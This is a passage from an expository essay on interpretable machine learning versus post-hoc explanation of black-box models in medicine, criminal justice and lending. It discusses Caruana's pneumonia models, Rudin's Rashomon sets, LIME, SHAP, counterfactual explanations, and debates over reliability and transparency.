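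The best evidence that reading a model's curves can prevent harm comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. But a simpler method, trained on the same kind of data, produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

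Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than average, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A hospital that sent them home because a model predicted low risk would have taken away the care that kept them alive. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned this pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it. They still decided not to use the networks on patients, because they could not tell what other patterns of this kind the networks contained. They chose logistic regression instead, although it was less accurate. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one coefficient.

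Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model to data on 14,199 of these patients, about 11% of whom had died. The model has a curve for each of 46 inputs and ten extra terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, whose effects depend on each other. It matched or slightly beat the more complex methods they compared it with. Its plots showed the asthma pattern and two others that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain each seemed to lower the risk of death. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

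The plots also revealed oddities in the records. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, where most people's heart rates lie, because the data contained no patients in that range. Staff had apparently recorded every normal heart rate as zero. The age curve was flat until 50, rose steeply after 66, and had a small jump at 67, which may be related to retirement. If the baseline risk is 10% and all the other curves are at zero, the age curve adds −0.27 for a patient under 50 and +0.35 for a patient of 86, giving risks of about 8% and 14%.

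Ordinary testing would not have caught the asthma problem. Researchers usually test a model on records they did not use to fit it, and the patients with asthma in those records had also received intensive care. A model that had learned the dangerous pattern would therefore have scored better on the test. In his slides for the talk *Transparent ML* (2017), Caruana imagines a model fitted to a million patients that, 95% of the time, ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who does not. He says it is still not safe to use until an expert can understand and edit it. A trial on new patients might also reveal such a problem, but some of them could be harmed first.

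A readable model helps experts notice a problem, but spotting this pattern still required someone who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. For chest pain, the researchers had only a suspicion and recommended further investigation. Editing the asthma curve does not fully fix the model either. Setting it to zero does not reveal how risky pneumonia is for patients with asthma who stay at home, because the records contain few such patients, and anyone who redraws the curve upwards has to guess how far. Experts may need new data to find out. Other inputs, such as wheezing, may also carry part of the same pattern.

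Another limit is that an additive model can be too large to check in full. Caruana and colleagues also fitted one with more than 4,000 terms, which predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Nobody could check every term, as the pneumonia researchers did with their 56. Caruana and colleagues instead looked at the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the main contributions came from frequent recent stays in hospital. This may be enough for a doctor who wants to understand one prediction, but it could miss another pattern like the asthma one in a term that nobody examined.

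Supporters of readable models also disagree about whether readability reduces accuracy. *Intelligible, Interpretable, and Transparent Machine Learning*, a statement from Microsoft, where Caruana worked, accepts that there is often a trade-off and presents additive models as a way around it. Rudin thinks the trade-off is largely imaginary for this sort of data.

### Choosing among near-equal models

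Rudin has a theoretical reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist for many problems. Any dataset is finite, and many different models may fit it almost equally well. If there are enough of these near-equal models and they differ enough from each other, some of them are probably simple. She calls the collection a Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. For a class of models F, an objective L and a small tolerance ε, the set is:

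R(ε) = all models f in F for which L(f) ≤ (1 + ε) × L(best model in F)

In the rule-list example, the best objective is 0.370. With ε = 0.03 the limit is 0.381, so list B, at 0.375, belongs to the set. A three-rule list that ignored sex and misclassified 350 people would also belong, because its objective would be 0.380. A court that objected to using sex could choose this list and accept ten more errors per 1,000 people.

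Rudin presents her argument as a conjecture about what usually happens. Readable models may exist but be very hard to find, because a Rashomon set can contain many models and still be a tiny fraction of all the possible ones. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that even large Rashomon sets of decision trees make up about 10^−37 percent of the possible trees. With only 20 yes-or-no features, there are about 8.4 × 10^18 trees with up to four questions in a row.

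If a program can list the whole set, the user doesn't have to express every preference mathematically beforehand. A hospital could fit the set once, look through it with its doctors, and pick a tree that avoids an expensive blood test. A lender could choose the tree with the most similar error rates for men and women. With an ordinary program, the experts receive one model, criticise it, and wait for the programmer to produce another.

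PRAXIS, a program by Heile and colleagues, produces such lists much faster for decision trees. It builds trees from the first question downwards. Before exploring a question, it uses a quick routine to fill in the rest of the tree on both sides reasonably well. If the resulting tree's objective exceeds the limit, PRAXIS drops the question. Otherwise it searches both sides for every subtree that fits within the limit, and when it finds a better subtree on one side, it allows more errors on the other.

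On the COMPAS data, PRAXIS took 0.09 seconds, while two programs that find the exact set took 7 and 65 seconds. On a dataset with 472 yes-or-no features, PRAXIS took 35 seconds, and the only exact program that finished took about 34 hours. Every tree PRAXIS returns can be checked against the limit, but it may miss some trees because the quick routine sometimes makes a good question look bad. Heile and colleagues compared its output with the exact set on 22 datasets and found that, on each dataset, PRAXIS found at least 98% of the trees on average. If PRAXIS finds no tree that meets some requirement, this is good evidence that none exists, but weaker than the proof CORELS gives.

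Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026), in *Falling Trees*, study how to identify the people at highest risk in emergencies after as few questions as possible. In a falling rule list, the predicted risk goes down with each rule, so the most urgent cases come first. A falling tree keeps this order but allows branching. Suppose the first question about a patient in intensive care leads to a predicted risk of death of 60% if the answer is yes, and to further questions if it is no. Then no group further down the "no" side may have a risk above 60%. The same condition applies wherever one answer ends the questions and the other continues them.

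Their program adds a penalty for every question at which both answers lead to more questions. A high penalty produces a plain list, and a low one allows a fuller tree. Across 21 datasets, falling trees generally made fewer errors than falling lists. They usually needed fewer questions than ordinary small decision trees to classify the people who had the predicted outcome, but were less accurate overall. Both datasets on reoffending were exceptions, so falling trees look more promising for hospitals than for courts. On the COMPAS data, falling trees took an average of 2.98 questions for people who did reoffend, while ordinary small trees took 2.70 and were about as accurate.

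Babbar and colleagues also found that the number of near-best trees varies widely between datasets. The COMPAS data yielded about 1,250 falling trees on average and a credit dataset yielded 538, but nine of the 21 datasets yielded only one. These small sets of trees are partly due to the strict conditions on the trees, and a looser tolerance would admit more. Still, users can't count on having much choice. An expert who dislikes the only model in a set must accept a less accurate one or turn to another kind of model.

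A large set creates a different difficulty, because models with similar accuracy may disagree about individuals. List A makes 340 errors and the list that ignores sex makes 350. The two disagree about only ten people if the second list makes all of list A's errors and ten more, but about 690 of the 1,000 if they have no errors in common. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage because it lets experts add requirements without losing accuracy, though she acknowledges that some researchers in her field disagree. A defendant who would be released under one list and detained under another may find it arbitrary that an official's preference decided the matter. The official should at least have to explain the choice, and readable models let the defendant see the alternatives.

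### What the approach costs

Rudin admits that interpretable models take more work. Restricting a model to a few rules or whole numbers turns an easy fitting problem into one that can be extremely hard in the worst case. Most explanation methods, by contrast, need only the derivatives of an existing model, which a computer can calculate quickly. CORELS and RiskSLIM can solve some of these hard problems, but only up to a certain size. Rudin wants methods that can handle scoring problems about ten times as large.

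People also have to decide what a readable model would look like in their field and prepare inputs that its users will understand. For photographs, a short list of pixels would explain nothing, so Rudin's group has designed networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples. Many organisations have no analysts trained to do this work. Rudin thinks the extra labour is worthwhile for high-stakes decisions because a flawed model costs more than the analysts' time. This is plausible for a tool that thousands of judges will use, but less obvious for a small hospital that needs a model for its own patients.

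Rudin thinks the hardest obstacle to overcome is that companies have little commercial incentive to build interpretable models. A company can charge for every prediction from a secret model, but nobody will pay repeatedly for three rules that fit on an index card. Companies that want to keep a model secret even have a reason to make it more complicated, since competitors could easily work out a simple one from its outputs. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and then releasing it to the public, which she thinks would appeal to universities and charitable foundations. The foundation-sponsored Public Safety Assessment is close to this arrangement. She expects her stricter rule to push companies out of selling reoffending scores and possibly credit scores. She concedes that if lawmakers applied it too broadly, companies might also avoid problems where machine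 learning would do some good.

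## The view that complex models can be explained after the fact

An organisation can avoid most of the cost of building a readable model by keeping a complex one and adding explanations. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) start by claiming that the most accurate models for large datasets are often too complex for even experts to interpret. They write that a simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex one needs a simpler model that approximates it. An organisation can then explain the same model differently to different people. A refused borrower might get a sentence about what to change, while a developer looking for faults gets the main influences on hundreds of predictions. Methods that need only a model's inputs and outputs also work on any model, so a company can replace its model without finding a new way to explain it.

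Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used such a method to find a fault in a text classifier. They had trained it to tell whether a message came from an online discussion group about Christianity or one about atheism, and it was right about 94% of the messages held back for testing. The explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. The classifier would probably do badly on messages from anywhere else, but nobody could have seen this from its test score. The fault is of the same kind as the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data, but the researchers found this one without a readable model.

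### LIME

The method that exposed the classifier is called LIME, for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It relies on the fact that a complicated curve often looks nearly straight over a short enough stretch. To explain one prediction, the program takes these steps:

1. It divides the input into parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of a photograph.
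2. It makes thousands of altered copies, each with some parts removed at random.
3. It runs the complex model on every copy and records the outputs.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. It fits a linear model to the recorded outputs, using only a few of the parts, and shows the user the coefficients.

The fit in the last step minimises this sum over all the copies:

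error = Σ weight × (complex model's output − linear model's output)²

Suppose a complex model scores defendants on two factors, a long list of prior convictions and youth (all figures invented). The score is 0.2 with neither factor, 0.5 with priors only, 0.3 with youth only and 0.9 with both. The defendant has both. With two factors there are only four possible copies, so the program can use them all. If removing a factor halves a copy's weight, the weights are 1 for the original, 1/2 for each copy with one factor and 1/4 for the copy with neither. The best linear fit is then:

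score ≈ 0.07 + 0.50 × priors + 0.30 × youth

It gives this defendant 0.87, close to the true 0.9. For someone with neither factor it gives 0.07, far from the true 0.2, because that copy had little weight.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail. If the model's output curves sharply even close to the case in question, no straight line will describe it well. The method may also divide the input into the wrong parts. A model that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to the tint of the whole picture, so removing patches can't show why the picture got that label. The program can at least measure how well the line fits the altered copies and report this with each explanation.

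### Shapley values

The weights in LIME are a rule of thumb, and different weights would have given different coefficients. Lundberg and Lee wanted a method with a firmer justification, and took it from a part of game theory that deals with dividing a team's winnings among its players. Their method, SHAP, starts from the score the model would give if it knew nothing about the person, reveals the inputs one at a time, and credits each input with the change it causes. The credit depends on the order, so SHAP averages over every order. For the same defendant, the calculation is:

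| Order | Credit to priors | Credit to youth |
|---|---|---|
| Priors, then youth | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Youth, then priors | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The two averages are the Shapley values. They add up to 0.7, which is exactly the difference between the defendant's score of 0.9 and the starting score of 0.2. With M inputs, the value for input i is a weighted sum over every set S of the other inputs:

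φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

Here f(S) is the model's score when only the inputs in S are known, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of assigning credit, the Shapley values, meets three requirements: the credits add up to the score, an absent input gets none, and an input's credit does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. LIME's total of 0.87 breaks the first requirement. Lundberg and Lee also derive a set of weights with which a LIME-style fit returns the Shapley values.

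Programs usually estimate SHAP values from a sample of the possible sets of inputs, because the number of sets doubles with each added input and exceeds a million with 20. Most models also cannot run with an input left blank, so the program fills the gap with values from other people in the data and averages the resulting scores.

Even exact Shapley values don't separate a feature's own effect from its interactions with other features. Priors alone add 0.3 to the score and youth alone adds 0.1, but together they add 0.7. SHAP splits the extra 0.3 equally between them, giving priors 0.45 and youth 0.25. Another model might simply add 0.45 for priors and 0.25 for youth, with nothing extra for the combination, and its Shapley values would be the same. If the court then discovered that the convictions belonged to somebody else, the score would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 under the first model and to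 0.45 under the second. A defence lawyer who had only the Shapley values could not tell which of these scores the defendant would get.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling people what would have changed the result. In their example, a bank tells a borrower that it refused her loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have agreed at £45,000. They want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and they argue that none of these aims requires explaining the model's inner logic. A company can also give such explanations without publishing its formula.

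To find such a statement, a program searches for a slightly different person whom the model would score differently. It keeps the model fixed and adjusts the inputs, whereas fitting does the reverse. If x is the real person, x′ the altered one and y′ the desired score, the program minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part penalises missing the desired score and the second penalises distance from the real person. The program raises λ until the score is close enough. For the distance d, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation, a measure of its typical spread in the data, and adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs.

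The two-input model gave the 25-year-old with three convictions a 59% chance of rearrest. Being 32 would lower that to 50%, and having two fewer convictions would lower it to 49%. If the typical spread is 8 years for age and 2 for convictions, the distances are 7/8 = 0.88 and 2/2 = 1, so the program reports the age. If the ages in the data were more alike, with a spread of 5 years, the distance for age would be 7/5 = 1.4 and the program would report the convictions, even though the defendant and the model are the same. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, chosen partly by what the person can change.

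Wachter and colleagues tested the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. Even this network had 941 weights. Their first distance measure produced absurd suggestions, including a negative grade average. With the measure above, the program found that one Black student with an exam score of 28 would have received an average prediction if the score had been 33.5 and the student's race had been different. This explanation showed that the network depended on race. None of the white students' explanations mentioned race, although the same network had scored them. They point out that a counterfactual that doesn't change race is no evidence that race was irrelevant. They expect large-scale statistics to be better than individual explanations at finding bias.

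Anyone able to run the model can check a counterfactual by entering the altered inputs, which is an advantage over LIME and SHAP. The counterfactual is true of the model but may not be good advice, because the search treats the inputs as independent. A borrower might have to change jobs to raise her income by £15,000, and the move could lower her score for job stability.

### Approximation and faithfulness

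Rudin holds that any approximation of a model must be wrong about some people. If it agrees with the model for 90% of them, a judge has reason to doubt every explanation, because any one could be among the 10% that are wrong. That gives the judge reason to doubt the model too. LIME's measure of fit partly answers this objection, because it can flag cases where LIME's linear approximation fits the model badly.

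An explanation can closely match a model's predictions and still describe a calculation the model never made. Rudin thinks this happened when the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS. Its reporters fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect after they allowed for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. But if COMPAS is not linear in age, race may have had an effect in the reporters' model only because a straight line fitted age poorly, and COMPAS need not use race. Rudin would call such explanations "summaries of predictions" to avoid this confusion.

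LIME and SHAP run the model on altered inputs, which reporters without access to COMPAS could not do. This helps, but SHAP can still assign importance to an input that the model ignores. Suppose a model uses only prior convictions, and its average score is 0.4 overall and 0.5 for Black defendants. One Black defendant scores 0.7. Under Lundberg and Lee's basic definition, revealing his race before his prior convictions raises the expected score by 0.1, and revealing it afterwards changes nothing, so race gets a Shapley value of 0.05, the average of the two. Programs can avoid this by treating the inputs as independent, which Lundberg and Lee allow as a simplification. Race then gets a value of zero, but the program also runs the model on unlikely combinations of inputs, such as an 18-year-old with 30 convictions, for which the scores may be meaningless.

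A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, but does not show how the network uses them. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on one photograph of a dog.

Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, accepts many of these criticisms of methods that explain one prediction at a time, and defends simple approximations of the whole model instead. A programmer can train a short rule list or small decision tree to imitate the black box's outputs. Páez compares this to the toy models scientists use, such as Boyle's law for gases, which are not strictly true but help people reason about something more complicated. On this view, an imitation succeeds if it helps users draw correct conclusions about the black box, which researchers have to test on users. This is a good reply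 to the claim that any inexact explanation is worthless. But physicists know roughly when Boyle's law becomes inaccurate, and a judge would need to know the same about the imitation before relying on it for a particular defendant.

### Disagreement and manipulation

LIME gave priors 0.50 and youth 0.30, while SHAP gave them 0.45 and 0.25. The differences are small, and both methods rank priors above youth. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, investigated how often explanation methods differ by more than this. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They mostly meant that the methods picked different top inputs, ranked them differently, or differed on whether an input raised or lowered the score.

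Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on the COMPAS data, German credit records, news articles and photographs. For a neural network fitted to the COMPAS data, which had only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Agreement was worse on news articles, where two methods usually put fewer than a tenth of the eleven most important words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP shared about 95% of their most important patches, but two methods that score individual pixels showed practically no agreement, with a rank correlation of 0.001.

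The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. A method based on the model's slope describes the effect of a tiny change, whereas SHAP compares the person with an average. Users need to know which they are looking at, and many apparently don't. When Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted they didn't know how to choose. A lender with conflicting explanations could choose the one that made its decision look best.

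Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, demonstrated that a dishonest developer can build a biased model whose explanations hide the bias. Páez cites a later result by Slack and others that counterfactual methods can be manipulated too. These demonstrations don't show how often anyone does this, but they are a strong reason for a regulator not to accept a vendor's explanations as proof that a model is fair. The regulator would do better to examine the model's scores for large numbers of real people.

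Explanations can also be unstable when nobody is trying to mislead. Páez describes experiments by Kindermans and colleagues in which adding a constant to the input data caused several explanation methods to attribute the model's output to the wrong inputs, even though this routine step did not affect the model's performance.

### An impossibility result

People often read a positive SHAP value as a sign that raising the input would raise the score, and a value of zero as a sign that the input doesn't matter. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that neither inference is valid in general. For example, suppose a lender predicts the risk of default from income alone, and an applicant earning £30,000 has a predicted risk of 0.6 when the average is 0.4. The SHAP value for income must be 0.2, because SHAP values add up to the difference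 between the prediction and the average, and income is the only input. But a slightly higher income could raise or lower her predicted risk, depending on the slope of the model's curve at £30,000, and a SHAP value of 0.2 is compatible with either.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits add up to the difference between the person's score and the average. It is linear if, when a model only adds up separate effects, each input gets the credit it would get alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a path from a reference case to the real one.

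The comparison group must also include cases outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and the class of models must be flexible enough to behave quite differently inside and outside that neighbourhood, as neural networks of reasonable size are. Bilodeau and colleagues can then take any behaviour near the applicant and any SHAP value, and construct a model that has both by adjusting the curve far away from her.

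They express the result in terms of a test that uses the credits to decide between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling. Its sensitivity is the chance of detecting a falling curve, and its specificity is the chance of recognising a rising one, each measured on the least favourable model. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin flip already reaches 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so without further assumptions nobody can guarantee that the credits do better.

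This is a claim about the worst case, and explanations might be more reliable for real models. So Bilodeau and colleagues fitted ten neural networks to each of several standard datasets and checked the explanations against what happened when they changed an input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output and at identifying which inputs mattered locally. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

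*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) plays down the theorem as the unsurprising finding that a linear summary cannot capture a highly non-linear model. This is a little unfair, because Bilodeau and colleagues also analyse a family of very simple curves and find that the credit has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. *Sum-of-Parts* also finds that crediting inputs separately fails even for simple functions when one group of inputs is correlated, and it proposes crediting whole groups of inputs together instead.

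Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. The lender can enter incomes from £25,000 to £35,000, leave everything else unchanged, and look at the scores. For very small changes, the slope of the score at the applicant's own income is enough. Neither approach neatly divides credit for the score among the inputs, but the applicant doesn't need that because she asked about her next application.

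### Rebuilding the model from its explanations

The strongest recent defence of explanation methods is a test by Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They reason that if an explanation correctly describes how a model uses its inputs, it should be possible to reconstruct the model's predictions from it. For SHAP, they take the values assigned to age and average them over people of the same age, which gives a curve, and they do the same for every other input. To predict the model's output for a new 23-year-old with four convictions, they read one number off each curve and add these numbers to a constant. They fit nothing else, so a good score cannot come from additional fitting that makes up for a bad explanation.

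Selbæk and Hammer applied the test to SHAP, LIME and two methods that produce curves directly. A partial dependence curve shows what the average prediction would be if everyone had the same age, for example, and their other inputs stayed the same. Accumulated local effects add up the changes in the prediction over many short steps in age. The study used four kinds of complex model on 13 real datasets and 9 artificial ones. A score of 1 means the rebuilt predictions match the model's perfectly, and 0 means they are no better than always giving its average output. On the real datasets, SHAP scored 0.80, accumulated local effects 0.71, partial dependence 0.70 and LIME 0.54. When they shuffled the values along each curve, all four scores fell below zero, so the test responds to what the explanations contain.

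SHAP's lead depends on correlation between the inputs. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when inputs are independent, adding up partial dependence curves gives the best possible summary of a model by separate effects. On five artificial datasets with independent inputs, SHAP was slightly worse than partial dependence. It did better on 12 of 13 real datasets, where inputs such as age and number of convictions tend to go together. Correlated inputs distort a partial dependence curve because the program has to combine each age with records that people of that age rarely have. In an artificial dataset with correlations of 0.85, the curves reproduced 91% of the variation in the outputs of a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), but only 54% of the variation in the outputs of a neural network.

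Selbæk and Hammer estimate that dependence between inputs causes a loss of 1% to 2% for typical tables, but their results suggest that the loss can be higher. Rescaling the partial dependence curves should not help when inputs are independent, yet it raised the score from 0.70 to 0.81 on the real datasets.

They also tested six measures, including their own, that researchers might use to judge explanations. They added noise to good explanations or shuffled them, and counted how often each measure scored the original higher than the altered version, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

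| Measure | What it rewards | Preferred the original to a noisy version | Preferred the original to a shuffled version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Credits that match the change in output when inputs are replaced by averages | 99% | 100% |
| Rebuilding the predictions | Curves that add up to the model's outputs | 96% | 100% |
| Max-sensitivity | Explanations that change little when the input changes little | 96% | 96% |
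| Infidelity | Credits that match the change in output after small random changes | 89% | 35% |
| Sparseness | Credit concentrated on few inputs | 36% | 29% |
| Complexity | Credit concentrated on few inputs, measured differently | 33% | 28% |

Sparseness and complexity usually gave a better score to the damaged explanation, because noise tends to inflate the credit of a few inputs. Neither was designed to measure faithfulness, but a vendor could quote a good score on either as evidence of it. Infidelity worked on noise but failed on shuffled curves, which keep the same effect sizes but attach them to the wrong values. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that the comparison may favour measures like their own, because they damaged the curves and not the original credits.

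Selbæk and Hammer think their results are some evidence against Rudin's view. They compared how often different predictors ranked a person with the outcome above one without it. The complex models did so 91.7% of the time on average, an additive model fitted directly to the data 90.0%, and predictions rebuilt from SHAP 89.5%. They take this to mean that an organisation can keep the more accurate black box and still give people nearly all the information they would have got from the additive model.

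The same figures also support Rudin. The black box's 1.7-point advantage comes from combinations of inputs, which curves for single inputs cannot show. People could see the part of the model that an additive model could have replaced, but not the part that justified keeping the black box. The additive model's curves would also be its actual calculation, whereas the SHAP curves missed about a fifth of the variation in the black box's outputs.

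The test does not measure whether anyone understands the explanations. An explanation that spread its information over forty inputs could score well and be useless to a loan officer. The test also does not check explanations of individual decisions, because the curves average over everyone with the same value of an input. A refused borrower's SHAP values could be misleading even if the averages were right. Selbæk and Hammer also note that their score does not show whether she can contest the refusal or find out how to reverse it. To find out how to reverse it, the lender would have to run its model again with her inputs changed.

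## The view that tested performance matters more than understanding

Some philosophers and lawyers think that thorough testing is often enough to justify using a model in high-stakes decisions. They ask how often the model is right, for whom, and compared with what alternative, and they would use a black box if it did best on those tests. Testing can show what a model does without showing how it works, as when a lender reruns its model with a different income.

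### Treatments that work before anyone knows why

The philosopher Alex London defended this view for medicine in 2019. He argues that engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the causes that matter. Doctors know far less about the body. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and nobody is yet sure why lithium stabilises mood.

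London also thinks that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer returning, until trials showed this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed cancer and died at higher rates than the control group.

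He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". Suppose a hospital screens 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are ill (invented figures). If a black box detects 90% of the cases and a readable model 87%, the readable model misses 30 more patients. Its readability would have to benefit patients enough in other ways to make up for those missed cases. Rudin would dispute that such a gap usually exists, at least for structured data. London's *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* extends the complaint to doctors, who routinely overestimate their own ability to diagnose and predict and undervalue statistical methods.

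London reads the pneumonia case differently from Caruana. London argues that the model was right to give patients with asthma a low risk of death if they received the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who could go home, which nobody had tested it for. London wants regulators to approve a model for named uses, as they approve a drug for particular illnesses. Developers would test the model on several datasets and then compare it with existing practice in a trial that measures what happens to patients. Hospitals would keep checking it afterwards.

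The comparison with drugs supports using a model only if it has passed such a trial. The asthma pattern shows that a good score on old records is not enough.

### Trusting a reliable process

People trust a thermometer without knowing how it works because thermometers are usually right. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this idea to an imaginary program that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that medical staff are justified in believing a dose is correct if the program is reliable, meaning that it produces trustworthy results most of the time.

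They list four kinds of evidence for reliability. Developers can compare the program's results with known solutions and experimental data, check whether a result reflects the core of the model or only some simplification in it, look at the record of earlier successes and failures, and ask experts to judge the results.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that post-hoc explanations don't solve the problem, because if a second program draws a heat map to explain the first, the doctor can't follow the second program either. This is a reasonable objection to a heat map, but it doesn't apply to a five-item scoring system, which needs no second program. They suggest that building interpretable models might defeat the purpose of using AI, but that would be true only if those models performed much worse than opaque ones.

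They don't settle how reliable a program must be, and "most of the time" is a poor standard for chemotherapy. Someone also has to establish that the program is reliable. In a footnote they call COMPAS "highly accurate", although a model with two features is nearly as accurate.

A doctor who is justified in believing an algorithm's prediction must still decide what to do. In one of their examples, an algorithm predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately. Another waits for the first symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both accept the prediction and put safety first, so choosing between the two approaches takes further deliberation. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of this argument compelling but still see reasons for fear. One is that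 a doctor who notices something unusual about the baby can't tell whether the algorithm has already taken it into account.

### Are judges any more transparent?

Judges give reasons for their decisions, but they may not know what influenced them. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold algorithms to a stricter standard than people. They cite a review that found prejudicial press coverage affects judges about as much as jurors, even when both try to be impartial. A judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may also search for a precedent to support it. Appeals correct only some of these problems, because higher courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible.

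Zerilli and colleagues still want algorithms to come with explanations. They think these explanations should resemble the reasons people give each other, such as the main factors and how much each one counted, and need not describe the model's internal workings. For example, a car insurer could tell a driver that she would have got the lowest price if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night.

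They would set stricter standards for decisions with higher stakes. Parole decisions, whether made by a person or a machine, would need regular checks on their results, while a web-ranking algorithm might need only a certificate before its release. They would probably accept a stricter standard for machines if machines became much more accurate and less biased than people.

Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think the apparent double standard arises because people wrongly believe they understand human decisions and so worry less about them, as Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society.

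Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that opaque AI worries people because it is opaque in a very different way from humans. Most people have some idea how a tired or prejudiced judge goes wrong, but few would have guessed that a classifier was using the word "Posting" to tell Christian messages from atheist ones. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations. If judges are as opaque as networks, this could equally be a reason to demand more of judges.

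A judge's written reasons are also useful even if they leave out the psychology behind the decision, because they state its grounds, and an appeal court can overturn it if the grounds are bad. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, call the equivalent for algorithms justifiability, the ability to help people understand why a decision is correct. They think it serves fairness and the right to contest a decision better than transparency does. Justifiability is harder to meet than the demand Zerilli and colleagues make. A defendant can learn from a list of weights that his age counted against him, but not why it should have.

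### Testing for discrimination

An algorithm may be easier than a person to test for discrimination. An investigator can enter a real application again, change one fact, and compare the scores. An employer who has rejected a Black applicant can't forget the interview and judge the same person again as a different race. Researchers instead send employers pairs of invented CVs under different names, which tests only the first stage of hiring.

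*Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2020) argues that this is possible because an algorithm has to be far more specific than a human decision-maker. Its developers must state which outcome it should predict and supply the records it will learn from, and an investigator can examine both choices. For example, anyone who knew that ImpactPro predicted healthcare costs could have objected to that target without understanding the model. The paper acknowledges that algorithms can also increase the risk of discrimination. Its argument assumes that investigators have access, so it does not support a vendor who keeps the model, its target and its data secret.

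Changing the applicant's race on a form will not reveal every problem. If the model ignores race but uses postcode, the score stays the same, although postcode may have much of the effect that race would have had. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) instead look for unjustified disparities, where decisions favour members of one group over similarly qualified members of another, regardless of intent or of whether anyone considered group membership. In a bail court, this would mean comparing detention rates for Black and white defendants who pose the same risk. The same test works on judges and algorithms, but it needs a good estimate of each defendant's risk, which arrest records may not provide.

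### Proving that a court applied a secret rule

Testing a model does not prove that an official used it in a particular case. An official could apply one rule to most people and quietly change it for somebody he dislikes. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to detect this without publishing the rule. The official first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which hides the rule but prevents him from later swapping it for another. After each decision, he proves that the committed rule produced it.

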